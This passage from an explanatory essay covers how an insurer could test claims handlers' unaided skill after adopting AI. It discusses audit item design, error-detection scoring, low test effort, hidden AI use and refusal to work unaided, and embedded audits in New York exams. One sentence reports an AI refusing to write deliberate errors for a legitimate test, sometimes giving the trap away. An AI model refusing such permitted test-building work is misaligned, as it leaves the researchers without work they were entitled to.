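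Both have counterparts in AI-assisted work. If the quality score rewards clear letters and quick replies, handlers may put the hours the AI saves into letters and replies and stop reading policies. Their letters will get better, but the score will be a weaker measure of how well they know the policies. They may also learn which headings the quality reviewers look for, or how to word a note so that an automated checker accepts it. A teacher quoted by Koretz and Béguin said of marking schemes, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

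Knowing the AI's habits is a harder case. A handler who has noticed that the system often forgets to deduct the policy excess, the part of a loss that customers pay themselves, can catch many errors by checking only that. This is a real skill if the claim is that handlers can check the current system, but it is closer to coaching, and may not last, if the claim is that they can check AI decisions in general. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports simulations in which adding six facts to one task, none of which made a difference to a human doing it, cut the share of runs with the AI's characteristic fault from nine in ten to four in ten.

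Delegation has no close counterpart in schools, except having someone else sit the exam. When the AI takes over an element, the handler's skill at it largely stops affecting the score. The handler may still be as skilled as before, but delegation removes some of the practice that maintained the skill and hides any decline, so an audit should start with the delegated elements.

### Writing the tasks

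The insurer can begin with a list of elements, marking who now performs each one and how much it matters to the fallback claim.

| Element | Who does it now | Importance to the fallback claim | Treatment in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what caused the damage | AI | High | Give raw photographs and reports, with no summary |
| Applying the policy's exclusions | AI | High | Include exclusions that seldom arise |
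| Noticing missing or contradictory evidence | AI flags it, handler follows up | High | Include contradictions with no flag |
| Recognizing cases that need a specialist | Handler | High | Count needless referrals as errors |
| Writing the decision letter | AI drafts, handler edits | Low | Accept a short note |
| Adding up repair costs | AI | None | Allow a spreadsheet |
| Finding facts on the usual case screen | Handler | None | Vary the layout |

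Koretz and Béguin recommend comparing several years' exam papers and reading the marking schemes and test-preparation materials to find what pupils might exploit. The insurer could use a few months of cases, its quality checklist, and the prompts and tips that handlers share. Repeated features are easy to spot this way, but omissions are harder because the designer has to think of everything that could have been there. Somebody who did the job before the AI was introduced is likely to be good at spotting omissions.

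The designer should also not treat the existing measure as the ability itself. Koretz and Béguin describe a panel that advised on using NAEP to check state exams. It concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm a state's gains, partly because the two tests differed in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin reply that if pupils can do the mathematics only in the state exam's format, this is usually evidence against the gain. A manager at the insurer might similarly object that handlers are no longer used to working from raw photographs. If the fallback claim is that they can do so, their lack of practice is a reason to test it.

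Koretz and Béguin propose two kinds of audit item. A content audit item tests something that matters to the claim but that the usual measure leaves out. For the insurer, this could be a case that depends on a rarely used exclusion and comes without an AI draft. A style audit item tests the same ability as an ordinary item but removes the ordinary item's familiar, irrelevant features. If the AI normally puts a coloured warning at the top of a case when two dates conflict, the style item would omit the warning and give the customer's date in a phone transcript and a different date on a plumber's invoice.

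A question's style can affect its difficulty a good deal. Koretz and Béguin cite a 2004 study of mathematics questions from an American graduate admissions test. People generally found a question easier when it resembled another in both content and style than when it resembled it in content alone. More surprisingly, questions that looked familiar but had different content were harder still. That suggests including cases that resemble an everyday burst pipe but require a different decision, although Koretz and Béguin consider the result's implications unclear.

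Style items are most useful when each is paired with an ordinary case that calls for the same judgment. If handlers do well on the ordinary cases but badly on the style items, they may be relying on the feature the style items lack. The style items may also just be harder, which is one reason to collect results before the AI is introduced. Every item's file should contain all the facts a handler needs and no sentence that hints at the answer.

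The checking claim needs a different kind of task, in which handlers review the AI's drafts, some containing planted errors. The insurer should probably insert the errors itself rather than ask the AI to do it. When the designers of the Straits Institute's test told their AI to state a falsehood, it refused, and sometimes its explanation gave the trap away, so they now insert the errors with code. Useful errors include statements the file does not support and omissions of important facts. Gan and Gan warn that planted errors only measure how well handlers detect the kinds planted, so the insurer should choose the kinds named in its claim. Trattner adds that designers should vary whether the AI's advice is correct independently of how difficult the task is. If all the errors are in difficult cases, handlers can do well by being suspicious of those cases.

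Marking has to count false alarms as well as catches, or a handler who rejects everything will get full marks. Gan and Gan use a standard index of sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A handler who catches 50 percent of the errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of the correct drafts has a d′ of about 1.64. One who catches 80 percent but changes 40 percent of the correct drafts has a d′ of about 1.09, and is worse at telling good drafts from bad despite catching more errors. Some correct drafts should contain surprising statements, so that handlers can't succeed by rejecting whatever looks odd.

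These tasks require many drafts. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 drafts with errors and 100 without give a standard error of about 0.25 for a team like the handler with a d′ of 1.64. A true d′ of 1.64 could then easily be measured as anything from about 1.15 to 2.13, and a true catch rate of 50 percent as anything from about 40 to 60 percent. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty in d′ comes from the correct drafts, so using 400 correct drafts instead of 100 would cut the standard error to about 0.16. If the insurer planted errors only as often as its AI makes them, 12 times in 100, it would need over 800 drafts to include 100 errors. It will have to make errors more common than in ordinary work, which may make handlers more alert than usual and inflate the results.

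### Tools, timing and sampling

The claim being tested should determine what people may use during the test. Trattner advises removing the AI and its equivalents and stating which other resources are allowed. The insurer's claim mentions the policy wording and the price guide, so handlers should have both. They should not have a search engine that displays AI-written answers. In the checking tasks, handlers must see the AI's drafts but should not have a second AI, unless they would have one at work. When the Straits Institute's researchers gave their model a faulty draft and its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs, so a handler with such a model could do well without checking anything.

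All the cases must be new to the people who take the test. Handlers may remember cases taken from old files, and the decision on record may be wrong or may have come from the AI. Gan and Gan therefore recommend unseen cases that independent experts have judged. For the insurer, two senior handlers could decide each case separately, without AI, and discard any they can't agree on.

Trattner also sorts new material by its distance from what people have practised. A near case resembles everyday work in both subject and evidence, such as another burst pipe with photographs. An intermediate case has the same subject but different evidence, perhaps only invoices and a phone call. A far case applies the same method to a different subject, such as storm damage. If the insurer is worried about ordinary outages, near cases are enough. But the AI may fail because the work has changed, for example after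 a new type of policy is introduced. Gan and Gan point out that people would then face unfamiliar cases. Testing for this requires several intermediate and several far cases, because a single case may not be typical of its category.

Trattner suggests testing people 7 to 14 days after they finish practising with the AI, with later tests if the aim is to learn about repeated professional use. A test after one week cannot show whether an effect lasts for months. This schedule suits a training course better than a job in which people use the AI every day. For the insurer, the most important interval is the one between audits, perhaps six months or a year of ordinary use.

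The insurer must also decide whether to score the first few cases. Riva and colleagues note that a drop in performance immediately after people lose their AI may reflect lower motivation or adjustment to new conditions, so an unscored warm-up would measure skill more fairly. But if the claim concerns the first hour of an outage, the insurer needs to measure any early drop too.

The baseline is the unassisted result from before rollout, which the insurer cannot collect later. If the cases used before and after are different, the second set may be harder. Trattner's solution is to rotate matched sets. Half the handlers take set A before rollout and set B a year later, while the other half take them in the opposite order. If set B is five points harder, the first half appears to decline by five points and the second to improve by five, so the error cancels out in the average. The insurer should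 first run a pilot and remove cases that nearly everyone gets right or wrong, since these can't show a change.

Nobody can know before rollout exactly which elements handlers will leave to the AI or which shortcuts they will find. Koretz and Béguin face the same problem with audit items inside exams. One of their designs puts several blocks of audit items on a common scale at the start, then alternates them over the years so that no block becomes too familiar. They also suggest adding new items once people's habits become clear. The insurer could do both by starting with a broad baseline, keeping some cases in reserve and adding new ones later. Taking the test also gives handlers practice, so the company might leave some of them out of the baseline and compare their first results a year later with those of colleagues who took it.

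No handler needs to take the whole test. In NAEP's 2017 mathematics test, each pupil answered two blocks of 15 questions from a larger pool, according to Teachers College, Columbia University's *About NAEP*. The insurer could write 60 cases and give six each to 40 randomly chosen handlers, which would produce 240 decisions, four on each case. Giving all 40 handlers the same six cases would produce as many decisions, but the result would depend heavily on which six the designer chose, because performance on one realistic task only weakly predicts performance on another. Trattner warns that more answers to the same few items cannot fully make up for having too few items. Six cases are too few to judge an individual fairly, which also gives managers less reason to use the results against anyone.

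### Starting without a baseline

Many organizations introduced AI without a baseline measure of people's unassisted ability. They cannot measure how much that ability has changed, but they can still test a claim about its present level. For example, the insurer needs no earlier result to test its claim that handlers will decide 80 percent of cases correctly. If they decide only 55 percent correctly, the outage plan is unsound, whether they lost the skill or never had it.

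Comparing groups can provide some evidence about causes. Koretz and Béguin show that audit items added to an exam after a few years may understate inflation overall, because they miss the early years, when inflation is often largest. The items can still reveal where inflation is worse. The insurer could compare the gap between ordinary cases and their style partners in teams that have used the AI for two years and in teams that started recently. A wider gap among the long-standing users would suggest that they have come to depend on features of the assisted work. This would not prove it, because the teams that adopted the AI first may have differed from the start.

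The insurer could also use an outside reference group. Koretz and Béguin suggest giving both ordinary and audit items to pupils in a place where the exam does not count, to find out how hard each type is when nobody has prepared for either. The insurer's equivalent would be a branch or partner company that has not adopted AI. These outsiders have little to gain from taking part, may have learned the job differently, and may try harder on some tasks than others. Koretz and Béguin recall a high-school trial in which most students left the difficult written questions blank. If outsiders skip the demanding audit cases, those cases will look harder than they are, and the insurer will attribute its own handlers' poor results to the cases' difficulty.

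The insurer may also be able to reconstruct part of a baseline from its archives. It could take cases from the year before rollout, remove the decisions, and have current handlers who never saw those cases decide them without AI. Experts would mark the old and new decisions without knowing which were which. The comparison would be imperfect, since the original handlers could call the customer and knew that real money was at stake. A first audit now would at least serve as the baseline for the next version of the AI.

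## Low stakes, effort and hidden use of AI

Low stakes protect an audit because they give people little reason to prepare for it. A claims handler whose pay doesn't depend on six audit cases won't spend the weekend studying exclusion clauses. But the handler may also have no reason to try, and may skim the photographs, guess and get back to work. The insurer will then mistake low effort for a lack of skill.

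### Which way low effort biases the result

Low effort makes people look less able than they are, which makes inflation look larger. How much this matters when researchers compare gains depends on whether effort changes. Suppose an audit score equals true ability, A, minus a deficit, D, which is what people lose by not trying. Between two audits the score changes by ΔA − ΔD. If the target score changes by ΔT, the gap between the two gains is

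ΔT − (ΔA − ΔD) = (ΔT − ΔA) + ΔD.

The part in brackets on the right is the real inflation, and ΔD is the error. A constant deficit cancels out, a growing one adds to the apparent inflation, and a shrinking one hides some of it. Suppose again that scores rise by 0.40 SD on the target measure and 0.10 SD on the audit. If the deficit grew by 0.10 SD over the same period, ability really rose by 0.20 SD, and a third of the apparent inflation comes only from a loss of interest. Koretz and Béguin therefore consider motivation a smaller problem for trends than for comparisons at a single date, though still a possible one.

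Careless mistakes do not cancel out when the capability claim is about an absolute level. If the insurer wants to know whether handlers decide 80 percent of cases correctly, every careless mistake lowers their measured accuracy.

Carelessness that is the same at both audits still shrinks measured gains and losses if more able people lose more points to it. Suppose handlers skip one case in ten at both audits. If their true success rate rises from 60 to 70 percent, their score rises from 54 to 63, which understates the gain by one point. If their true rate falls from 70 to 50 percent, their score falls from 63 to 45, which understates the loss by two points.

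At work, the deficit may well grow, because the novelty of a first audit has worn off by the third and the test has become a chore. Handlers who have had AI drafts for a year may also find raw invoices more tedious than they used to and give up on them sooner. The insurer would then mistake some of their lost patience for lost skill.

### How much effort matters

One way to measure the deficit is to offer people money at the last minute. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) gave tenth-graders in two American and three Shanghai high schools a 25-minute mathematics test. It had 25 questions from past rounds of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that has no consequences for those who take it. Just before the test, the researchers gave each pupil in a randomly chosen American group an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and said they would take back a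 dollar for every question the pupil got wrong or left blank. Pupils in Shanghai got a similar offer in local currency. The pupils didn't know about the money beforehand, so it could affect only how hard they tried.

The American pupils who stood to lose money got about 1.4 to 1.6 more questions right, or 0.20 to 0.23 SD. In Shanghai the difference was about a quarter of a question, which could easily have been chance. The researchers doubt that the test was simply too easy there, because the strongest Shanghai school showed the largest gain. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) found the same contrast between the countries after adding a fourth Shanghai school.

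The money had little effect on the scores of the weakest American pupils, who attempted more questions but couldn't answer them correctly. This supports the worry that carelessness lowers the scores of able people more than those of weaker people.

From these results, the researchers estimated that extra effort would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 PISA mathematics rankings. Andreas Schleicher, a PISA official, told The Hechinger Report that he disagreed that not paying pupils distorts international comparisons. That estimate relies on a long extrapolation from two American schools. There is stronger evidence that some groups try much less than others when nothing is at stake, because that finding comes from random assignment.

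Most testers can't run such an experiment, so they look at response times instead. A rapid guess is an answer that comes too quickly for anyone to have read the question and worked it out. The tester chooses a fixed threshold, such as three seconds, or derives one from the pattern of response times, and counts any faster answer as a guess. Test-takers don't notice the timing, and it can identify someone who starts conscientiously and later loses interest.

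*To What Degree Does Rapid Guessing Distort Aggregated Test Scores?* (Rios, Deng and Ihlenfeldt, 2022) combined 25 studies of low-stakes tests with 443,264 participants. On average, 28.3 percent of participants guessed rapidly at least once, and 6.9 percent of all answers were rapid guesses. Rapid guessing lowered group averages by 0.13 standard deviations.

People often quote a much larger figure, 0.59 SD, from a 2005 review by Steven Wise and Christine DeMars. As Rios and colleagues explain, that review compared groups who took the same test under high and low stakes, so its result does not estimate how much rapid guessing lowers scores in an ordinary low-stakes test. But 0.13 SD may understate the total effect of low effort, since someone who reads a question but gives it little thought is counted as trying. The share of answers flagged as rapid guesses also depends on the threshold. Methods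 based on percentiles of response time flagged 6.2 percent of answers, while fixed limits of a few seconds flagged 2.7 percent.

The tests behind the 0.13 SD figure were all multiple-choice. A handler who has to write a decision can't guess in two seconds, but to check effort the insurer could log whether the handler opened the plumber's invoice before deciding.

### Whether low-stakes trends can be trusted

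Koretz wrote that he left the fifth-grade results out of his 1991 district study because they were potentially misleading, but that motivation isn't a serious threat to most other studies of score inflation. Phelps replied that motivation is "a mortal threat" to such studies, because effort on tests without stakes varies by age, gender, ethnicity and other factors.

Effort does vary between groups. In the payment experiment, American boys improved by 1.8 questions and girls by 1.0, which suggests that the boys had been trying less. Education Week's *If Students Aren’t Trying on International Tests* (2018) describes a study that classed 14 percent of Korean pupils as not taking PISA seriously, compared with about 23 percent in the United States and 67 percent in Brazil. Such differences can bias comparisons between groups on a single low-stakes test, but they don't bias a trend unless effort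 or the mix of people changes.

Phelps's objection matters more when the gap is small, so it is weak against the famous cases and fairly strong against the typical ones. In Kentucky, reading scores rose by 0.75 SD more on the state exam than on NAEP. Even if Kentucky's pupils had tried as hard on NAEP in 1992 as the Americans who were playing for money, and as little in 1994 as those who weren't, the drop in effort would explain less than a third of that gap. A drop that large could explain all of the 0.18 SD gap in reading for white fourth-graders in Texas, though there is no evidence that one occurred. The recent average gap, 0.05 SD every two years, is so small that a modest decline in effort could produce it.

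Rising pressure on the target test could also reduce effort on the audit, and the gap would then grow without any inflation. In the study that Education Week describes, countries whose pupils reported more high-stakes exams had more pupils who didn't take PISA seriously. A comparison between countries can't show that the same happens over time within one school system, but this version of Phelps's objection would worry an audit designer most.

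PISA provides some evidence on whether effort drifts. The OECD, the intergovernmental organization that runs the test, randomizes the order in which pupils take its parts. In 2022, pupils in OECD countries who took reading in the second hour scored 14 points lower than those who took it in the first. The drop was about as large in 2018, so fading effort during the test can't explain why scores fell between those years. After the 2025 round, the OECD found that reading scores had, more often than not, fallen more steeply since 2018 among pupils who took reading first.

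It also counted pupils who gave the same answer to every item in a set that included both "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily at school". Such pupils were slightly rarer in 2025 than in 2018. These checks could miss pupils who tried a little less from the start. Still, PISA is a low-stakes test, and its scores fell substantially without an increase in the obvious signs of disengagement.

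### Getting people to try

People tend to do worse as a test goes on, which is a reason to keep tests short. In the American payment experiment, the money raised the share of correct answers by 3 percentage points in the first half and 8 in the second, mostly because unpaid pupils stopped answering. In PISA's hour of mathematics in 2022, pupils answered 48.1 percent of questions correctly at the start and 44.2 percent in the last section. However, Rios and colleagues found no clear relation between the length of a test and the harm from rapid guessing, perhaps because even the shortest test had 26 questions. Six cases in half an hour seems a sensible limit for the insurer. It could also rotate the order, so that each case comes first for some handlers and last for others, and check whether people do worse towards the end.

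*Improving Test-Taking Effort in Low-Stakes Group-Based Educational Testing* (Rios, 2021) reviewed 53 studies of attempts to make people try harder on tests, with 59,096 participants in total. On average, these attempts raised both effort and scores by 0.13 SD. Rewards increased effort most, followed by making the test more relevant to the people taking it. The two did not differ significantly in their effect on scores. Redesigning the test or promising feedback made almost no difference.

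In an audit, relevance has the advantage of giving nobody a reason to prepare. The insurer can truthfully tell handlers that it needs to know whether its outage plan would work and that the results won't affect anyone's pay.

Rewards are riskier because a reward for a good score gives handlers a stake in the result. The envelope of dollar bills avoided this because it was a surprise, but handlers who were paid last year will expect payment this year. A small payment for taking part is safer, though it gives handlers less reason to try hard. If the insurer rewards scores, it should keep the amount small and the same at every audit, since changing it could change how hard handlers try, which could look like a change in skill.

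*The Behavioralist Goes to School* (Levitt, List and colleagues, 2012) found substantial effects from both financial and non-financial rewards in experiments with thousands of pupils. According to the Fordham Institute's summary of the later published version, prompt payment worked better than delayed payment, and pupils did not try less on low-stakes tests once the rewards had stopped.

A large organization could measure the deficit directly by rewarding a random half of the participants at each audit. If the rewarded half scored five points higher both times, low effort would be lowering scores by about the same amount at each date and would mostly cancel out when the two audits were compared. But with 40 handlers and six cases each, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of at least six points, which is too large to detect a five-point deficit. Reducing the standard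 error to two points would take about 400 handlers.

The insurer might instead remove the results of people who clearly didn't try, but this can distort the average more than their carelessness did. Suppose 30 handlers can decide 70 percent of cases correctly and 10 weaker ones can decide 40 percent, so the true average is 62.5 percent. If the weaker handlers guess on half their cases and get a fifth of those right, their score falls to 30 percent and the overall average falls to 60. Removing all ten handlers' results raises the average to 70, so an underestimate of 2.5 points becomes an overestimate of 7.5.

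*Evaluating the Impact of Careless Responding on Aggregated-Scores* (Rios, Guo and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which careless answers lowered the average score by about 0.20 SD once they exceeded 6.25 percent of all answers on an easy test, or 12.5 percent on a harder one. Removing unmotivated test-takers inflated the average by as much as 0.42 SD when carelessness was related to ability.

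Dropping only the guessed answers is usually better. In the example, this would give the correct 62.5 if the insurer averages over handlers rather than answers and the weaker handlers guessed on cases no harder than the rest. If they guessed on the hardest cases, the result would still be too high. The insurer should choose a rule before the first audit, apply it unchanged at every date, and report the results with and without it.

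The insurer can also ask handlers how hard they tried. *A Large-Scale Study on the Effects of Motivation on Academic Test Performance* (2025) suggests asking after the task, when answers seem to reflect effort better, but warns that they can be unreliable. Placing audit cases within ordinary work avoids much of the difficulty, because handlers then have their usual reasons to try.

### Secret use of AI

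Bored test-takers used to do badly, but a handler who doesn't want to read a case can now paste it into an AI system and do well. Secret use of AI makes people look more able than they are, which hides both inflated capability and any loss of skill. Low effort biases an audit in the opposite direction, so the two errors may partly offset each other, but auditors can't rely on that.

Even a few people secretly using AI can hide a decline in unassisted skill. Suppose handlers' unassisted success rate has fallen from 70 to 67 percent and the AI gets 88 percent right. If one handler in seven secretly submits the AI's answers, the average will be 70 percent and the test will miss the decline.

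The best evidence on how often people secretly use AI on tests comes from hiring, where they have much more to gain than in a low-stakes audit. Employers commonly let applicants take ability tests unsupervised, and Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf warned in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* that language models threaten this practice. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool looked for the effect in large archives of applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test. If many applicants had started cheating, average scores should have risen after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were statistically significant, as tiny differences often are in large samples, but they were close to zero and inconsistent in direction.

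These results are reassuring about widespread cheating, but less so about cheating by a few applicants. If 2 percent of applicants had each gained a full SD, the average would have risen by only 0.02 SD, though the employer might have hired several of them. The results also don't transfer easily to a workplace audit. Handlers have less to gain than applicants, but they use AI on this kind of case every day, and some may open it out of habit.

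Written job applications show what can happen when nothing stops people from using AI. RM Compare's *When Written Applications No Longer Signal Ability* describes a 2025 paper by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert on the online labour market Freelancer.com. Employers there valued customized applications before language models arrived, but applications later lost their value as a guide to ability. RM Compare has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a rival method of assessment. Writing an application with AI also isn't cheating unless somebody has forbidden it, so the paper is evidence about unrestricted writing tasks rather than tests with rules. But an audit in which handlers receive a case by e-mail and return a written decision by Friday is much more like a job application than an ability test.

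Supervision is the simplest protection. Phelps describes Chile's university admission test, for which the testing agency trains and pays its own 25,000 supervisors, and school staff never see the questions beforehand. The insurer needs only a room, company computers with the AI and the open internet switched off, and a supervisor from outside the claims department.

Supervision can make a test feel more important than it is, so the insurer should explain that the supervision is there to enforce the access regime. The insurer should also supervise every audit in the same way. If people secretly use AI in an unsupervised baseline and can't do so in the supervised audit that follows, their lower scores will look like a loss of skill.

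If staff work remotely, the insurer could supervise a random subset and compare their results with everyone else's. A much higher average score among unsupervised handlers would suggest secret AI use. The insurer could also check response times, since a long, correct decision submitted within a minute of the handler opening the file is suspicious.

### Refusing to work without AI

Some people won't take part in an audit if it means giving up their AI. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to repeat an earlier experiment (METR, 2026). In early 2025 it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers listed tasks they intended to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, and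 the developers recorded how long each task took.

By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and more of them declined to join. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR forbade AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

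The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, though both estimates were also compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were those for which AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part, but it believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason they were missing.

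METR measured how much AI speeds people up. The direction of the bias is harder to predict in an audit, which measures what people can do alone. Those who refuse may be people who have lost the most skill and would rather not find out. They may equally be experts who could do the work but hate doing it slowly. METR's account doesn't show that its developers had become less able.

Suppose 40 handlers all scored 65 percent at the baseline. A year later, 30 would still score 65, but the other ten would score 45, so the true average is 60. If those ten refuse to take the audit, the measured average stays at 65 and the decline is missed. Comparing the same people at both dates doesn't help, because the 30 who remain haven't changed. Without knowing anything about the missing ten, the insurer can say only that the average for all 40 lies between about 49 percent, if the ten would have got everything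 wrong, and 74 percent, if they would have got everything right. The insurer should publish the refusal rate beside the score, count unfinished cases instead of dropping them, and check whether those who refused had unusual baseline results.

Some of METR's proposed remedies suit an audit well. One is giving everyone fixed tasks, so that people can't hold back the tasks they would least like to do without AI. The insurer's audit already does this. Another is running shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that more people comply. Working without AI for half an hour of paid time is a much smaller request than doing half of one's real work without it for months. METR also considered having each developer use AI for all tasks or for none, but expected this to drive away more people and make effects harder to detect.

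Unlike METR, an employer can make attendance part of the job while attaching no consequences to the score. This should reduce refusal, but people who resent being there may not try, so the insurer would have to watch for rapid or empty answers. The insurer also has a reason to collect its baseline early, because METR expects its own selection problems to get worse as AI improves. If refusal rises between audits, comparing the audits won't cancel the resulting bias.

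## Audits embedded in ordinary work

An embedded audit puts audit items inside the official exam or among the day's ordinary cases. Guessing, secret use of AI and refusal are less of a problem there because people already want to do well.

### Why put audit items inside the exam

Koretz and Béguin proposed "self-monitoring assessments" for schools, which are exams that include some audit items alongside the usual questions. Researchers would compare how pupils did on the two kinds.

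They wanted an alternative because separate audit tests are scarce and awkward to use. NAEP, for instance, has no seventh-grade results to compare with a state's seventh-grade exam. Where a second test exists, the pupils and schools that take it may differ from those that take the exam. Audit questions inside the exam reach the same pupils on the same day. If pupils can't tell which questions are for the audit, they have equal reason to try on all of them.

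Embedding an audit removes the protection of low stakes, because teachers would prepare pupils for the audit items if they knew what to expect. Embedded items therefore work only while they are hard to predict.

Koretz and Béguin think that making the whole exam unpredictable would be impractical, because examiners would have to write far more questions and would struggle to compare one year's exam with the next. Adding a few audit items is more manageable. They might also discourage narrow preparation, since teachers who know the exam contains surprises have less to gain from such preparation.

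### How coaching shifts the scale

Most of an exam's questions are new each year, so higher marks could mean better pupils or easier questions. To tell which, examiners repeat a few questions, called linking items, from one year to the next. If pupils do better on the linking items, the examiners conclude that pupils have improved. If pupils do better only on the new questions, the examiners conclude that the new questions are easier.

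This works only if the linking items stay equally difficult. Koretz and Béguin use a standard model in which the chance that a pupil answers a question correctly is

P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

Here θ is the pupil's ability, β is the question's difficulty, γ is the chance of guessing correctly, and α is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The formula depends on ability and difficulty only through their difference, θ − β, so making a question one unit easier has the same effect as making the pupil one unit more able. Examiners tell the two apart by assuming that the difficulty of the linking items hasn't changed. If teachers have coached pupils on those items or very similar ones, the examiners will record the effect of the coaching as a gain in ability. Because the linking items set the scale for the whole exam, the error spreads to every score.

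This is an identification problem, meaning that more than one explanation fits the data. Adding audit items later doesn't solve it. Suppose pupils get 60 percent of the linking items right in the first year and 70 percent in the third. Examiners also add audit items in the third year, and pupils get 54 percent of those right. Pupils may have improved by ten points, with the audit items 16 points harder than the linking items. Or they may have improved by four points and gained the other six from coaching, with the audit items only ten points harder.

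If the exam had included the audit items from the start, it would be clear how much of the gain on the linking items carried over to them. For example, if pupils had got 50 percent of the audit items right in the first year, the gap between linking and audit items would have grown from 10 points to 16, so six points of the gain on the linking items would not have carried over.

### Five designs

Koretz and Béguin describe five ways to embed audit items, and most of the differences between them come from this problem.

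| When the audit items enter | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| From the first exam, with the same items each year | Measures inflation from the start | Designers must guess what teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn the items |
| From the first exam, with several sets used in turn | Gives teachers less chance to learn the items | Needs a larger and more varied stock of items |
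| After a few years | Designers can target shortcuts that teachers really use | Can't measure the inflation that came before |
| Some from the start and more later | The early items put the later ones on the original scale | Takes up the most room and fails if teachers have coached the early items |
| Later, after a trial on pupils elsewhere | Shows how hard the items are without coaching | Costs more and depends on schools with little to gain |

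The simplest design suits an exam whose writers already know what they will neglect, such as part of a standard they plan to test lightly. The writers could also give the audit items to only a sample of pupils in the first year, so most teachers would have no chance to hear about them.

The trial elsewhere resolves the ambiguity in the example above. Pupils in a place where the exam doesn't count would answer both the linking items and the audit items. If they did ten points worse on the audit items, ten of the 16 points would be due to harder items and six to coaching. This assumes the audit items are harder by the same amount in both places, which may be false if the other schools teach a different curriculum.

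Once audit items are in the exam, researchers can look for further inflation by fitting the model twice. One version keeps the difficulty of the linking items fixed from year to year, and the other lets it change. If the second version fits clearly better and the linking items have become easier relative to the audit items, coaching is a likely reason.

Researchers who add audit items late can still look for groups in which the gap between ordinary and audit items is unusually wide. Koretz and Sheila Barron tried a rough version of this in Kentucky in 1998 by comparing new questions with ones the state had repeated. In three of four mathematics comparisons, new questions were somewhat harder relative to repeated ones in the schools whose scores had risen fastest. They found no such pattern in reading. Koretz and Béguin suspect that the method could detect more, because Kentucky's new questions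 resembled its old ones, so coaching for the old ones probably helped with both.

### The New York trials

Koretz and colleagues ran the first three trials of embedded audits in New York's fourth-, seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics exams. NAEP results had already shown that the state's scores were inflated, so the trials were meant to test whether audit items could detect inflation, not to measure its size.

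To find what teachers might exploit, the researchers sorted several years of exam questions by the standard each one tested. The exam had never tested some standards and had tested others very narrowly. A standard might cover several ways of moving or resizing a shape, for instance, but every question was about rotation. The researchers took most of their audit items from existing tests, including NAEP and the Massachusetts and Pennsylvania state exams. Some items covered material missing from New York's standards, and these were the most open to objection because nobody had told schools to teach it.

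In the first trial, the researchers put six audit items at random positions in each version of a separate test the state used to try out new questions. The samples were small, and pupils may not have tried hard. The second trial used the real exam. The state divided schools into four representative groups, each with its own set of trial questions alongside the questions that counted. This gave the researchers plenty of pupils, but they could add no more than four audit items to each version.

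The third trial was unplanned. New York responded to concerns about score inflation by lengthening its exams and adding questions on standards it had not tested before, and the researchers used these questions as audit items. This gave them more items per pupil, but the state's contractor had chosen the items.

None of the trials had results from before inflation began, so the researchers faced the identification problem. For each pupil they took the share of ordinary questions answered correctly and subtracted the share of audit items answered correctly. That difference, D, has three parts:

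D = I + δ + error,

where I is inflation and δ is any difference in difficulty that has nothing to do with inflation. To remove δ, they compared two groups of pupils, a method called difference-in-differences. One group had scored up to three marks below the "proficient" standard the year before. These are the pupils whom schools have most reason to coach. If the gap between ordinary and audit items is 12 points for them and 9 points for everyone else, the extra 3 points suggest extra inflation.

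This reasoning requires δ to be the same in both groups. The researchers thought that was reasonable because many audit items differed from ordinary ones only in incidental ways. But pupils who get nearly everything right can't show much of a gap on any pair of tests. Some of the extra gap among pupils near the pass mark could therefore come from their middling ability.

The researchers discarded nearly half the versions, leaving thirteen, because the difference between scores on two short sets of questions was too unreliable to interpret. The same problem affects comparisons of assisted and unassisted scores.

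The fourth-grade results were the clearest. In all seven usable versions, pupils just below the standard did worse on the audit items, relative to the ordinary ones, than other pupils did. All seven differences were statistically significant, six of them at p < 0.001. Poorer pupils also showed a wider gap in some versions, but the pattern was weaker. In the third trial, their extra gap was about a third as large as that of pupils just below the standard.

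In most of the seventh-grade versions, pupils found the audit items hardly any harder than ordinary ones, which suggests that the items didn't work as audits. Only two seventh-grade versions were usable, and both showed the expected pattern for pupils just below the standard. In eighth grade, one of the two usable versions from the second trial showed the expected pattern and the other showed essentially no difference. Two eighth-grade versions from the first trial showed no clear pattern.

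The eighth-grade version from the third trial was too unreliable to use, perhaps because the ordinary questions were almost as unfamiliar as the audit items. New York seems to have made that exam less predictable. If the official test no longer rewards narrow preparation, that is encouraging, but it leaves little difference between the two kinds of question for an audit to measure.

The researchers also say they may have made some items too similar to the ordinary questions. They wanted to avoid differences in difficulty unrelated to coaching, but some items may have been so familiar that coaching helped with them too. The trials are good evidence that embedded items can reveal where inflation is worse, at least in fourth grade, but weak evidence that a designer can rely on any particular item to do so.

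The idea has had little influence on testing since then. Koretz and Béguin foresaw a political obstacle, because everybody in a school accountability system benefits from larger gains and audit items can only leave those gains unchanged or reduce them. They concluded that embedded audits would need either a change of policy or an independent organization with no stake in high scores. Claims department managers who get bonuses for accuracy would have the same reason to avoid embedded audits.

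### Switching the AI off at random

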